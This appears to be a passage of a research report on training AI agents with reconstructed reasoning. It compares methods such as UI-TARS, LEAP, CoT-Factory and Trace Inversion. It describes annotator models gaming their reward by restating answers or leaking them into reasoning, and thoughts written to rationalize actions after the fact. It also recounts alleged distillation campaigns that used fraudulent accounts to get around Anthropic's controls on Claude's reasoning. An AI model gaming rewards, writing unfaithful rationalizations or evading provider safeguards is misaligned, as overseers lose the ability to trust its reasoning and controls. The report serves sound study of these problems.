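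The comparison between short and reflective thoughts is cleaner, but Claude or another annotator had to make up both kinds. The student learned more from the reflective reconstructions than from the short ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reflective style helps the student correct itself.

A student trained on the mixture did almost as well when it skipped the thought and wrote only a one-line action, which bears on whether its thoughts are faithful. The 1.6-point gap may be noise, since three runs of a different OpenCUA agent under identical settings ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. So the student probably didn't need to write a thought to find its actions on most of the tasks it could do. It might still use the thought when it does write one. Even equal success rates wouldn't rule that out, because there are usually several ways to finish a task.

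### Explaining actions that had no reason

Wang and colleagues built partly on ActRe, a method from *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024). While an agent works on a task, it sometimes samples an action at random. The method prompts a second model to explain that action, then inserts the explanation before the action as though the agent had thought of it first. Successful attempts become training data and are contrasted with failed attempts at the same task.

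In ActRe's original use, the action was chosen at random, so the explanation never describes how the teacher chose it. The explanation can still be good training material, because if a random action led to success, there was probably a good reason to take it, and the explanation may give that reason. A recorded person did have a reason for clicking, so an explanation of the click might be true, but nobody can check.

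Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea in *UI-TARS*, a computer-use agent from ByteDance, using their own recordings of people on PCs and about 150,000 public recordings from phones and websites. The annotator saw the task, the previous steps with the thoughts already written for them, the current screenshot and the action. They also prompted it to show particular patterns of reasoning, such as breaking the task into parts, noticing that a milestone has been reached, or reflecting on a failed step. These patterns reflect what the developers want the student to do, and a person doing a routine step, such as opening a familiar menu, probably didn't reason this way.

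Qin and colleagues warn that a thought written this way may match its action only "at a superficial level", with no causal link between the two. Because the annotator is given the action in advance, it can write a thought that fits the action but omits the reasoning that would have led to it.

### Writing the thought first and checking the action

Their remedy is to sample forwards, which means writing thoughts answer-blind and keeping those that lead to the recorded action. An early version of UI-TARS makes several attempts at each step:

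(r̂ᵢ, âᵢ) ~ UI-TARS-early(h), keeping r̂ᵢ only if âᵢ = a

Here *i* numbers the attempts, up to a fixed maximum.

The method works best when the person did something predictable. If the early model has a 50% chance of choosing the recorded action on each attempt, eight attempts will almost certainly include a match. If its chance is 2%, because the person used an obscure keyboard shortcut, eight attempts will include a match only about 15% of the time. Yet a student would gain most from explanations of unusual actions.

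Developers must also decide what counts as a match, since two clicks on the same button rarely hit the same pixel. One solution is to borrow the rule that Wang and colleagues use to score agents against recordings. A click counts if it falls inside a box around the target, and typed text counts if it is close enough to the original. The next section covers Zhu and colleagues' measurements of the downsides of matching on terminal commands.

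Qin and colleagues overstate what forward sampling does when they say it ensures the reasoning is causally aligned with the action. A matching action doesn't show that the thought made any difference. If a message box has only an "OK" button, the model will click it whatever it writes first, so every thought passes, including irrelevant ones. There's also a risk of circularity. If the early model had already trained on ActRe-style explanations, it would have learned to write justifications, and forward sampling would produce more of them.

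Even so, with forward sampling the model can't tailor its thought to the action, because it hasn't seen the action yet. An instruction can't prevent such tailoring. It is unknown whether student models learn more from thoughts sampled this way. Qin and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of annotation.

Qin and colleagues test one trained student, UI-TARS-7B, with thoughts switched on and off by the prompt. Annotators had written its training thoughts to explain people's recorded actions. On three benchmarks similar to its training data, which score the share of steps it gets right, the student did slightly worse with thoughts when given a single attempt. Qin and colleagues attribute this to faulty reasoning, such as references to objects that aren't on the screen. With 16 or 64 attempts per step, it did better with thoughts. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks for which it had no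 training data, it did clearly better with thoughts even on a single attempt.

Perhaps the student has learned the right click for familiar screens, where its thoughts contribute little, but needs them when a screen is new. If so, whether a student's thoughts are faithful could depend on how familiar the task is.

### Forbidding the annotator to use the future

*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) describes LEAP, in which a teacher with information hidden from the student corrects the student's mistakes. The student first trains on demonstrations. In two of the test environments, these contained actions but no reasons, so GPT-4o wrote the reasons. Its prompt for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, includes the rule "Use only the observations up to the current timestep to justify the action." A similar prompt for WebShop, a simulated online shop, bans information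 from future observations.

An experiment from the correction stage shows why such a rule is worth having. Choudhury and Sodhi gave the teacher the locations of all the important objects in ALFWorld and varied how freely it could use them. A teacher that used the secrets least produced a student that succeeded in 73.1% of games. A moderate teacher raised that to 91%. When the teacher revealed the secrets openly, the student's success fell to 5.2%. It had learned from reasons and actions that depended on facts it couldn't see. (The teacher's actions changed as well as its reasons, so the wording of the reasons wasn't the only cause.)

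The moderate teacher's reasons are full of hindsight that nobody could detect by reading them. Given that a kettle is on the stove burner, the teacher writes that kettles are likely to be on stove burners. This is common knowledge and the history supports it, but if the kettle had been in a cupboard, the teacher could have written just as reasonably that people keep kettles in cupboards. This hidden selection of reasons to fit the known location helped the student, because over many games it learned where objects in ALFWorld tend to be.

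LEAP's labelling rule is only an instruction. GPT-4o receives the whole trajectory in one file and has to ignore the observations that come after the step it is labelling. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) has a stricter rule for reasoning about a proposed action. Its annotator must treat the action's result and everything later as "sealed", including any summary written with hindsight, even where the summary describes earlier events. But the sealed text is still in the annotator's input. Leaving out the later observations, as He and colleagues and Qin and colleagues do, is safer.

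Even with them left out, the annotator still sees the action and has to justify it. Choudhury and Sodhi even suggest a motive in their WebShop prompt. They tell GPT-4o that the agent often settles for an imperfect product because it has a limited number of steps, and ask for a reason that "rationalizes why it's good to finish the task by clicking on buy now". The shopper may have been in a hurry, but may equally have thought the product was perfect. They did this because their student models tended to browse until time ran out and score nothing.

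### One click, two motives

Here is a made-up case that gets past all of these safeguards. Someone has to copy the March sales total from a spreadsheet into a report. When they open the spreadsheet, a box says that it contains links to other files and asks whether to update them. They click "Don't Update". They might have had either of these motives:

- *Freeze*: the report needs the March figures as saved, and an update could change them.
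- *Caution*: the links could bring in data from a source that nobody has checked.

The task and the screenshot support both *Freeze* and *Caution*. Neither thought depends on anything that happens later, so both satisfy LEAP's rule. Suppose each would lead to this click 95% of the time, and that people in this position think *Freeze* 80% of the time and *Caution* 20%. Suppose the annotator, which was trained on a lot of security advice, instead gives *Freeze* a probability of 30% and *Caution* 70%.

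The logged search at the High Plains step made some thoughts more probable than others, but this click doesn't, because both motives lead to it equally often. The annotator's probabilities therefore stay at 70% for *Caution* and 30% for the other motive. If the annotator samples a motive from these probabilities, it matches the person's motive 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7). Forward sampling from the same model gives the same result, because 95% of attempts pass the check with either motive.

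The choice matters when the student gets a slightly different task, such as reporting today's sales total. A student that reasons in terms of *Freeze* would recognize that this task needs current figures and click "Update", while one that learned *Caution* would decline the update again and report an old number.

The rest of the recording might reveal the motive. Suppose the person then types "as of 31 March" next to the total, which they would do 50% of the time under *Freeze* and 5% of the time under *Caution*. The annotator's probability for *Freeze* should rise from 30% to 81%, but under LEAP's rule the annotator must ignore the note. The rule is meant to keep facts that the student can't know yet out of the thought. But the person already had the motive before clicking, and their later actions are evidence of it. A developer could let the annotator use those actions to choose between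 motives, then check separately that the finished thought mentions only what was on the screen at the time.

Developers could also ask the people they record to explain their actions. The workers in Wang and colleagues' project reviewed their recordings before submitting them, which would have been a good time to ask why they made a few of the clicks. Qin and colleagues had people write thoughts, but for corrections to the agent's own mistakes. People can rationalize too, and may not remember why they clicked something. But developers could still compare the annotator's guesses with a few hundred answers collected soon after the work.

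## CoT-Factory: reconstructed thoughts tested against the originals

In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues used a system called CoT-Factory to compare students trained on original and reconstructed thoughts. They hid the teacher's thoughts in trajectories that included them, had an annotator reconstruct the thoughts, and trained one student on each version. WebSailor's developers didn't make this comparison, and recordings of people at work can't support it because they contain no original thoughts.

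The agents in this study work in a terminal, where they type commands to run programs and edit files. The trajectories come from the dataset described in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026). An open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted 1,535 synthetic tasks based on professional work in 25 fields, including chips, physics and astronomy. The 2,852 attempts that passed the filters average about 53 turns. Because the model is open, its original thoughts were available for comparison.

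### Learning to go from action to thought

WebSailor and OpenCUA prompted a general-purpose model to explain each action. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a model for this task in two stages.

In the first stage, another open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the history at a recorded step, then wrote its own thought and chose its own action. The action didn't have to match the recorded one, because each pair of thought and action only had to show how a thought leads to an action. In one example, the recorded agent wrote a release audit at step 16, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, given the same history, decided to look through the log of past code changes first. Zhu and colleagues collected these pairs at 70,724 steps and discarded any with malformed actions or with empty, unfinished or repetitive thoughts.

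In the second stage, they turned the pairs around. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to write the thought when given the history and the action:

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: h → (r̃, ã)

Annotator in training: (h, ã) → r̃

The trained annotator then filled in the missing thought at each step of the real trajectories. Its input was the history and the action at that step, without the next observation or anything later.

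The annotator is given the action when it writes a thought, but it was trained on tens of thousands of thoughts that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote before choosing an action. This gives it an advantage over an annotator that is only prompted to justify an action. If it learned perfectly, it would sample from the posterior p(r | h, a), as the ideal annotator would, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's prior instead of that of the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

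Training on long trajectories takes a lot of computing time because each step needs the whole history before it, so the model would process the opening commands dozens of times. Zhu and colleagues process each shared history once and attach every step's action and thought to it as a branch. This cut computing time from 471 GPU hours to 86 without changing what the model learns from each example.

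### Steering the thought towards the action

A history can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, while the action may be a single command. The annotator sometimes wrote thoughts that would have led to a different action. Its first attempts were acceptable 85.4% of the time for histories under 16,000 tokens, but only 63.3% of the time for histories of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by using classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. They hid the action in some of the training examples, so the same model could also write thoughts from the history alone. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. The annotator computes the scores once without the action (l_u) and once with it (l_c), then combines them:

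l = l_u + w(l_c − l_u)

When *w* is 1, this is just l_c. Zhu and colleagues set *w* to 2, which doubles the difference that seeing the action makes.

Suppose a program fails because it can't find a setting, and the recorded action prints the environment variables (settings the terminal passes to programs). The annotator has written "The missing setting should be in the" and is choosing between "file" and "environment".

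| | Score for "file" | Score for "environment" | Chance of "environment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the action | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| With the action | 1.5 | 2.0 | 62% |
| Guided, *w* = 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 88% |

The guided score for "environment" is 1.0 + 2 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 3.0, and for "file" it is 2.0 + 2 × (1.5 − 2.0) = 1.0. Conditioning on the action already made "environment" more likely than "file", and guidance makes it even more likely.

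Guidance raised the share of acceptable first attempts from 69.54% to 89.36%. Given up to eight attempts per step, the annotator produced an acceptable thought for 99.84% of steps with guidance and 88.18% without it.

It also moves the annotator away from Bayes' rule. If guidance worked on whole thoughts instead of single tokens, setting *w* to 2 would give each thought a weight of p(r | h) · p(a | h, r)², which counts the action as evidence twice. At the High Plains step, even with the teacher's exact priors, the probability of *Colorado* would rise from 69% to 86%, and *Check* would fall from 17% to 3%. The annotator would write the reason that best fits the action more often than the teacher had it.

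### Checking each problem and plan

A thought can lead to the right action and still contain mistakes, so a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, checks each thought. It first judges whether the thought could reasonably lead to the action. Then it splits the thought into the problems identified and the plans made, each with any supporting analysis. For each problem or plan, it checks that the history supports it, that the facts and arithmetic are right, and that the thought doesn't present an expected result as already observed. The whole thought is rejected if any check fails.

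In the example above, the thought might state a problem (the program can't find the database address) and a plan (print the environment variables to see whether the address is there). If an earlier error message was about a password, the stated problem fails the check. If the plan is worded as if the variables already "show" that the address is missing, it fails too, because the agent hasn't printed them yet.

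When all eight attempts at a step fail, the student still sees the action and its result, but doesn't train on a thought for that step.

Splitting up the thought mattered because when Zhu and colleagues asked a model to judge whole thoughts, it would accept a thought once and flag the same thought as a hallucination the next time. They compared the two kinds of check by training student models and testing them on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of realistic terminal work.

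| How they produced the thoughts | Student's success |
|---|---|
| Annotator trained on 10,000 steps, no check | 23.3% |
| Annotator trained on 70,000 steps, no check | 31.3% |
| The same, checking whole thoughts | 30.6% |
| The same, checking each problem and plan | 37.3% |
| The same, with guidance as well | 38.0% |

The improvement from 31.3% to 37.3% is nine more successes out of 150 (three attempts at each of 50 tasks), so its true size is uncertain. Guidance added one more success. It saved computing time by reducing the number of rejected thoughts, but there is little sign that it made the accepted ones better for students.

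The checking model is not given the original thought, so it can test whether the history supports a reconstruction but not whether the reconstruction matches the teacher's reasoning.

### Why forward sampling leaves gaps

Zhu and colleagues also tried forward sampling. An open model wrote thoughts without seeing the recorded action, and the researchers kept a thought only if it led to that action. The first attempt succeeded for 40.74% of steps, but 26.27% still had no accepted thought after eight attempts.

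If all steps were equally hard, a 40.74% chance of a match on each attempt would leave less than 2% of steps unmatched after eight attempts. The actual share is higher, so the failures must be concentrated at steps where the open model hardly ever does what the teacher did.

Forward sampling was less complete and also slower, taking 1,243 GPU hours compared with 623 for the guided annotator. But Zhu and colleagues don't report training a student on the thoughts it produced, so the ones that did match might have been just as useful as the annotator's, or better.

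### How the students did

The main result is for a student with 4 billion parameters, tested on all of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three attempts per task. Before this training, it succeeded 18.35% of the time. Its success rate rose to 28.46% after training on the teacher's original thoughts and actions, and to 26.96% when the reconstructed thoughts were used instead.

When Zhu and colleagues removed the thoughts and trained on actions alone, success fell to 3.33%. The student already reasoned before acting, so this training probably taught it to stop reasoning. The actions-only score is therefore a poor baseline, because training with almost any sensible thoughts would have beaten it. The comparison with the untrained student is more informative.

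Zhu and colleagues measure how much of the benefit of the original thoughts the reconstructed ones recover:

(26.96 − 18.35) / (28.46 − 18.35) = 8.61 / 10.11 ≈ 85%

The percentages fit 89 tasks with three attempts each, or 267 attempts. If so, the student succeeded 49 times before training, 76 times after training with the original thoughts, and 72 times after training with the reconstructed ones. The reconstructed thoughts thus produced a gain of 23 successes, 85% of the 27 gained with the originals. Four more successes would have raised that share to 100%, and four fewer would have lowered it to 70%. The reconstructed thoughts clearly helped, but the test is too small to show exactly how close they came to the originals.

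The same student also took other tests, including GAIA and three more benchmarks for general agents.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Reconstructed thoughts | Original thoughts | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | 28.75% | 34.58% | 36.67% | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 18.35% | 26.96% | 28.46% | 85% |
| GAIA | 44.85% | 43.03% | 47.88% | none |
| VITA-Cross (everyday services) | 10.00% | 19.00% | 18.50% | 106% |
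| AutomationBench (business software) | 19.71% | 27.23% | 27.61% | 95% |
| DeepPlanning (planning under constraints) | 21.25% | 23.96% | 28.96% | 35% |

Zhu and colleagues add two more measures, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts on each version of Terminal-Bench. Averaged over all eight measures, the recovery is 68% for this student and 64% for a student with 9 billion parameters.

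Those averages slightly overstate recovery because the formula counts any score below the untrained student's as zero. On GAIA, training on the reconstructed thoughts lowered the smaller student's score by 1.82 points and the larger one's by 3.88, while training on the original thoughts raised both. Counting those drops as negative recovery would reduce the averages to about 61% and 52%.

Zhu and colleagues examined the GAIA result and found that the students sometimes failed to submit a final answer, a problem the researchers attributed to a bias in the synthesized data. The students trained on the original thoughts learned from the same recorded actions and improved, so the reconstructed thoughts must have contributed to the problem, though it isn't clear what in them caused it. The check is applied to one thought at a time, and a bias like this might be visible only across many thoughts.

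### Varied thoughts taught students more

The annotator's sampling temperature also made a large difference to the students' scores. At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it chooses less probable ones more often. On the 50-task subset, students scored 18.7% when the annotator wrote at temperature zero, 31.3% at 0.3, 36.7% at 0.7 and 38.0% at 1.0.

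The result at temperature zero was poor partly because the annotator writes the same thought every time, so a second attempt can't fix a mistake. Only 67.3% of steps ended up with an acceptable thought. From 0.3 upwards, nearly every step had one, yet the students kept improving as the temperature rose. Zhu and colleagues think that a higher temperature lets the annotator show several valid ways of reasoning about similar situations, and that students learn more from the variety.

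This fits the High Plains example, in which random draws from the posterior preserved the teacher's mix of thoughts but matched its actual thought less often than always writing *Colorado* did. So the temperature that produces the best students may also make each reconstructed thought less likely to match the teacher's.

### Rewarding reasons that make the action likely

The two main alternatives to CoT-Factory select or reward thoughts by how probable those thoughts make the recorded action. Both were designed for questions with known answers, where they worked well.

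Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) present the first, Reinforcement-Learned Teachers, in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. Their "teacher" is what this report calls an annotator. It is given a question and its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. A student model is then given the question and the explanation, and the annotator's reward increases with the probability the student assigns to the solution.

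On its own, that reward has an obvious loophole, since the annotator can simply repeat the solution. So Cetin and colleagues subtract a penalty when the explanation contains tokens that the student, seeing only the question, would find improbable. Leaving out some smaller terms, and writing *h* for the question, *r* for the explanation and *a* for the solution, the reward is:

log p(a | h, r) − λ · KL(annotator ‖ student)

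KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the annotator's and the student's predictions for each token of the explanation. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A 7-billion-parameter annotator trained this way produced better teaching material than the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 39.17% before training, 46.60% after training on tidied-up reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and 49.50% after training on the new annotator's explanations. When Cetin and colleagues removed the penalty, the annotator learned to repeat the solution, and its student averaged 34.10%, lower than before training.

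Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) arrive at something similar from probability theory in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. They want to raise p(a | h), the probability that a model reaches the right answer by any line of reasoning. Computing this directly would mean adding up every possible thought, so they use a lower bound:

log p(a | h) ≥ E[log p(a | h, r)] − KL(q(r | h, a) ‖ p(r | h))

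Here *p* is the model being trained, *q* is the annotator, which sees the answer, and E is the average over thoughts that the annotator writes. The first term is high when those thoughts make the answer probable. The second subtracts a penalty when the model would be unlikely to write them without seeing the answer. The inequality is a variational bound, and its two sides are equal only when the annotator samples from the model's true posterior, p(r | h, a).

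The High Plains step shows what each term does. If the model in training has the teacher's priors, the overall probability of the logged search is 0.35, with a natural logarithm of −1.05.

| What the annotator writes | First term | Penalty | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *Colorado* | −0.22 | 1.20 | −1.43 |
| Random draws from the posterior | −0.65 | 0.40 | −1.05 |

If only the first term counted, an annotator that always wrote *Colorado* would score highest. With the penalty included, random draws score higher than that annotator and reach the maximum.

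Zhou and colleagues point out that the two parts of Cetin and colleagues' reward correspond to these two terms. They also found that an annotator trained directly on the bound could learn shortcuts, such as leaking the answer into its reasoning. So they trained the annotator on reasoning the model had produced without the answer, giving more weight to reasoning that led to correct answers. CoT-Factory's annotator also learns from thoughts produced without the answer, but those thoughts don't have to lead to the recorded action.

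A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 36.99% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. Training on 1,000 questions raised its average to 40.41% with the original reasoning and 45.41% with Zhou and colleagues' reconstructions. Some of the difference between the two may come from variety, since the student trained on eight weighted reconstructions per question in one case and a single original in the other.

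Even with the penalty, a better annotator doesn't guarantee a better student. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) explains that the penalty discourages the annotator from writing thoughts the model would rarely have, but doesn't make it cover all the thoughts the model commonly has. An annotator could become very good at one narrow style of reasoning when it can see the answer, while the student's reasoning without the answer hardly improves.

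### The rivals' students fell below the untrained model

When Zhu and colleagues applied these ideas to the terminal trajectories, the results were bad. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 10.48% with thoughts from a Reinforcement-Learned Teacher and 13.10% with thoughts selected in the style of Variational Reasoning. The untrained student scored 18.35%. Both trained students did worse than the untrained one on all eight measures. (So did a student trained with Trace Inversion, a method for imitating hidden reasoning, which scored 13.48% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.)

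The Reinforcement-Learned Teacher's reward kept rising during training, but its thoughts became less varied and it got worse at following instructions. Only 35.52% of its first attempts passed CoT-Factory's check. Its thoughts were also unusually easy for the student to predict, which Zhu and colleagues take as another sign that the thoughts had become too uniform.

These results don't show that the full methods fail, because the versions tested here may have been weaker. Zhu and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning reward only as the student's log-likelihood for the recorded action. If they left out the penalty, Cetin and colleagues' own experiment suggests that students would end up below the untrained model. Zhu and colleagues' version of Variational Reasoning selects thoughts by action likelihood. Zhou and colleagues also weigh how natural a thought would be without the answer,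 and their main version measures how often the thought leads to a correct answer. When they replaced that measure with plain likelihood, their student's mathematics average dropped from 45.41% to 43.01%.

### Why a false thought can predict an action well

Likelihood is a poor guide to truth because it depends only on how strongly a thought points to the action. Suppose an agent converts a file of 1,200 customer records and the new file has only 1,150. The recorded action reruns the conversion with duplicate removal switched off. Here are two made-up thoughts:

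- *Careful*: 50 records are missing. The script may have removed duplicates or skipped rows with bad dates, so test one of those.
- *Careless*: 150 records are missing because the script removes duplicates, so rerun it with duplicate removal off.

After *Careful*, at least two commands are still sensible, so the recorded one might have a probability of 0.4. *Careless* nearly states the command, so the probability might be 0.9. A method that selects by likelihood would choose *Careless*, even though its subtraction is wrong and it presents a guess as a fact. Zhu and colleagues show real cases where the action was less probable after the teacher's original thought than after a reconstruction that contained an arithmetic error or misread the situation.

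The wording of a thought also affects how probable the action is. An action's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small changes add up. If rephrasing a thought without changing its meaning raises the log-probability of each token in a 50-token command by 0.02, the total rises by 1, and the command becomes about 2.7 times as probable.

The penalty in the variational bound helps against thoughts that just copy the answer, but it wouldn't reliably catch *Careless*. It depends on how likely the model would be to have the thought without seeing the action, and small models often make arithmetic mistakes and jump to conclusions anyway. Neither term in the bound measures whether a thought is true.

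Selecting thoughts by likelihood is no better at identifying the teacher's real reason. At the High Plains step, *Colorado* has a higher likelihood than *Check* even when the teacher was thinking *Check*.

### Useful reasons may not be the teacher's

The annotator may not have worked out what the teacher was thinking, even if a student learns almost as much from the reconstructed thoughts as from the originals. The annotator learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so where that model and the teacher would take the same action for different reasons, the annotator should tend to supply DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reason. That reason may be just as useful to the student. In the mathematics experiments, students even did better with reconstructed reasoning than with the originals, an advantage that resemblance to the originals can't explain.

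The reconstructed thoughts in CoT-Factory could still be fairly close to the teacher's, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are related models and may reason in similar ways. Zhu and colleagues could have checked this by comparing each reconstructed thought with the hidden original and counting how often the two gave the same reason, but they don't report doing so. They also don't test whether the students' thoughts are faithful.

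Both students were small, so it is also unclear whether the results extend to larger models. Zou and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the same trajectories with the original thoughts, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 46.82% to 60.67%. A model that size may already reason better than CoT-Factory's 4-billion-parameter annotator, and might gain much less from the annotator's thoughts.

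The trajectories and the histories used to train the annotator all came from one dataset. Zhu and colleagues hope to use the method on recordings of people and on trajectories from models whose reasoning is hidden. An annotator trained on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's thoughts would explain a person's actions less well, because people may act for reasons that the model would rarely write down.

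## Trace Inversion: imitating reasoning that a provider keeps hidden

Zhu and colleagues hid their teacher model's reasoning from the annotator but kept it for comparison. With most commercial models, only the provider has the original reasoning. Anyone who wants to train a student on it has to start from the model's answers and any summary the provider shows.

### What providers show, and why

GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial reasoning model from OpenAI, returns an answer and an optional summary of its reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that the summaries have a median length of about 592 tokens and that the hidden reasoning is typically about four times as long. (OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning, so it reports how many tokens the model used.)

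A summary can leave out nearly everything of interest. In one printed example, the question gives two vectors, a and b, and asks for the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b. The summary lists the steps in general terms, misdescribes the first as computing "k as a + b", and then dwells on wanting to make everything clear. The answer reveals more because it contains the whole derivation.

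Providers hide the full reasoning partly to protect their investment. A student usually learns more from a strong model's reasoning than from its answers alone, so showing the reasoning helps competitors. Zhang and colleagues add that showing it can also expose private information, safety policies or a developer's confidential instructions. Anthropic explains in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that summarising Claude's reasoning makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model.

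### Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude in some prompts to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out, which would produce training data in bulk.

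If that is right, DeepSeek was using Claude as an annotator and collected reconstructed reasoning rather than Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the completed responses were Claude's own. If they were, the teacher and the annotator were the same model, which removes the errors from mismatched priors. But a model can still be wrong about its own methods, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was about how it adds numbers.

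Anthropic reports that it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, but it didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have replied in public. China's Ministry of Commerce has answered later US accusations of the same kind. In a summer 2026 statement about Moonshot, the ministry rejected the accusations as lacking evidence and complained of a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre).

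The ministry responded again on 9 September, after a US advisory named DeepSeek and Moonshot, and called the allegations groundless (Deccan Chronicle, *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'*, 2026). An article in Chinese state media quotes the ministry describing distillation as a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Neither reply addresses the specific claim about reasoning written for completed responses.

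By September, Anthropic was accusing DeepSeek of getting around its controls to collect Claude's original reasoning directly. It counted over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July. It also alleged that another developer, Zhipu, had used Claude to clean up captured reasoning before training on it. An annotator given captured reasoning can read the original, whereas WebSailor's annotator had to guess at it.

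It's unclear how much this helped the companies. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an argument for US sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a given campaign improves a model. Controlled experiments give better evidence of how useful reconstructed reasoning is.

### How Trace Inversion works

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech introduced Trace Inversion, a method to test whether hiding reasoning stops others from benefiting from it. They first collect reasoning and answers on a set of questions from an open reasoning model, whose full reasoning anyone can read. Another model condenses each piece of reasoning into a summary like those a commercial provider shows. The researchers then fine-tune a model, called the annotator, to reconstruct the full reasoning from the question, answer and summary.

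In the notation used earlier, with *s* added for the summary, the arrangement is:

Open model: h → (r′, a′), with s′ a summary of r′

Annotator in training: (h, a′, s′) → r′

Annotator in use: (h, a, s) → r̂

In the last line, *a* and *s* come from the teacher whose reasoning is hidden. The student then trains on the question, the reconstructed reasoning r̂ and the teacher's answer. A second version of the annotator works without summaries.

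CoT-Factory's annotator was trained in much the same way, but it wrote one short thought per action, and a larger model checked each thought. Trace Inversion's annotator writes thousands of tokens per question, and the student trains on them unchecked.

The summary gives the annotator something CoT-Factory's annotator didn't have, a description of the teacher's reasoning rather than just an answer that resulted from it. Suppose the provider's summary of the High Plains step mentions considering where the orogeny took place, and that the probability of this is 0.6 if the teacher was thinking *Colorado*, 0.1 if *Recall* and 0.05 if *Check*. The geography-minded annotator, which slightly favoured *Recall*, would then raise its probability for *Colorado* from 47% to 85%. A summary that mentioned only choosing the next page would fit all three thoughts equally well, so it wouldn't change the annotator's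 probabilities.

### Half the words in common

Zhang and colleagues tested how close the reconstructions come by using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. Its reasoning is open, so they could withhold it from the annotator and compare it with the reconstructions afterwards. The annotator was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The open model that supplied its training examples was usually R1-Weak, their name for a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to reason from R1's outputs.

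The overlap metric is an F1 score, which combines the share of the reconstruction's tokens that appear in the original with the share of the original's tokens that appear in the reconstruction. A score of 100 means the two contain the same tokens.

| Annotator | Average length in tokens | Overlap with R1's reasoning (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only, with summaries | 979 | 35.36 |
| Trained on R1-Weak, without summaries | 5,434 | 49.01 |
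| Trained on R1-Weak, with summaries | 4,972 | 52.76 |
| Trained on R1 itself, with summaries | 5,767 | 64.42 |

R1's real reasoning averaged 6,131 tokens. Training clearly taught the annotator to write at something like R1's length and in something like its words. It doesn't follow that the annotator found R1's grounds for its answers, because the score ignores the order of the words and what they mean. Take three made-up explanations:

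- *Original*: The lamp brightens because the resistance fell, not because the voltage rose.
- *Reversed*: The lamp brightens because the voltage rose, not because the resistance fell.
- *Reworded*: A drop in the circuit's opposition to current makes the bulb glow more strongly.

If we count whole words, *Reversed* scores 100 against *Original* even though it gives the opposite reason. *Reworded* gives the same reason as *Original* but scores 15, because the only word they share is "the".

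Two solutions to the same problem will also share many words even if their reasoning differs, because both repeat the question's terms and symbols and work towards the same answer. Here, that answer often comes with a derivation that the annotator can read and expand. R1-Weak learned its phrasing from R1, so an annotator trained on R1-Weak also picks up R1's "Wait" and "let me check". Zhang and colleagues don't report how much two of R1's own attempts at the same question overlap, which would be a useful comparison.

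Length also has a large effect. The prompted annotator scored 26.77 on ROUGE-1, a similar measure of shared words. Based on the average lengths, text that short could score at most about 28, even if every word in it came from the original. The annotator's low score may therefore reflect the shortness of its output more than any failure to follow R1's reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues treat these scores as side diagnostics. Their main test is whether students improve.

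### What the students gained

The main student was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows its scores on JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam) and MATH500 (500 competition problems). R1 is the teacher throughout, and the reconstructions come from the annotator trained on R1-Weak.

| What the student trained on | JEEBench | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
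| Nothing further | 28.3% | 71.2% |
| R1-Weak's own reasoning and answers | 19.7% | 63.2% |
| R1's answers | 21.6% | 61.0% |
| R1's summaries and answers | 24.0% | 63.0% |
| Reconstructed reasoning, without summaries | 29.7% | 66.4% |
| Reconstructed reasoning, with summaries | 36.3% | 71.8% |
| R1's real reasoning | 43.7% | 72.2% |

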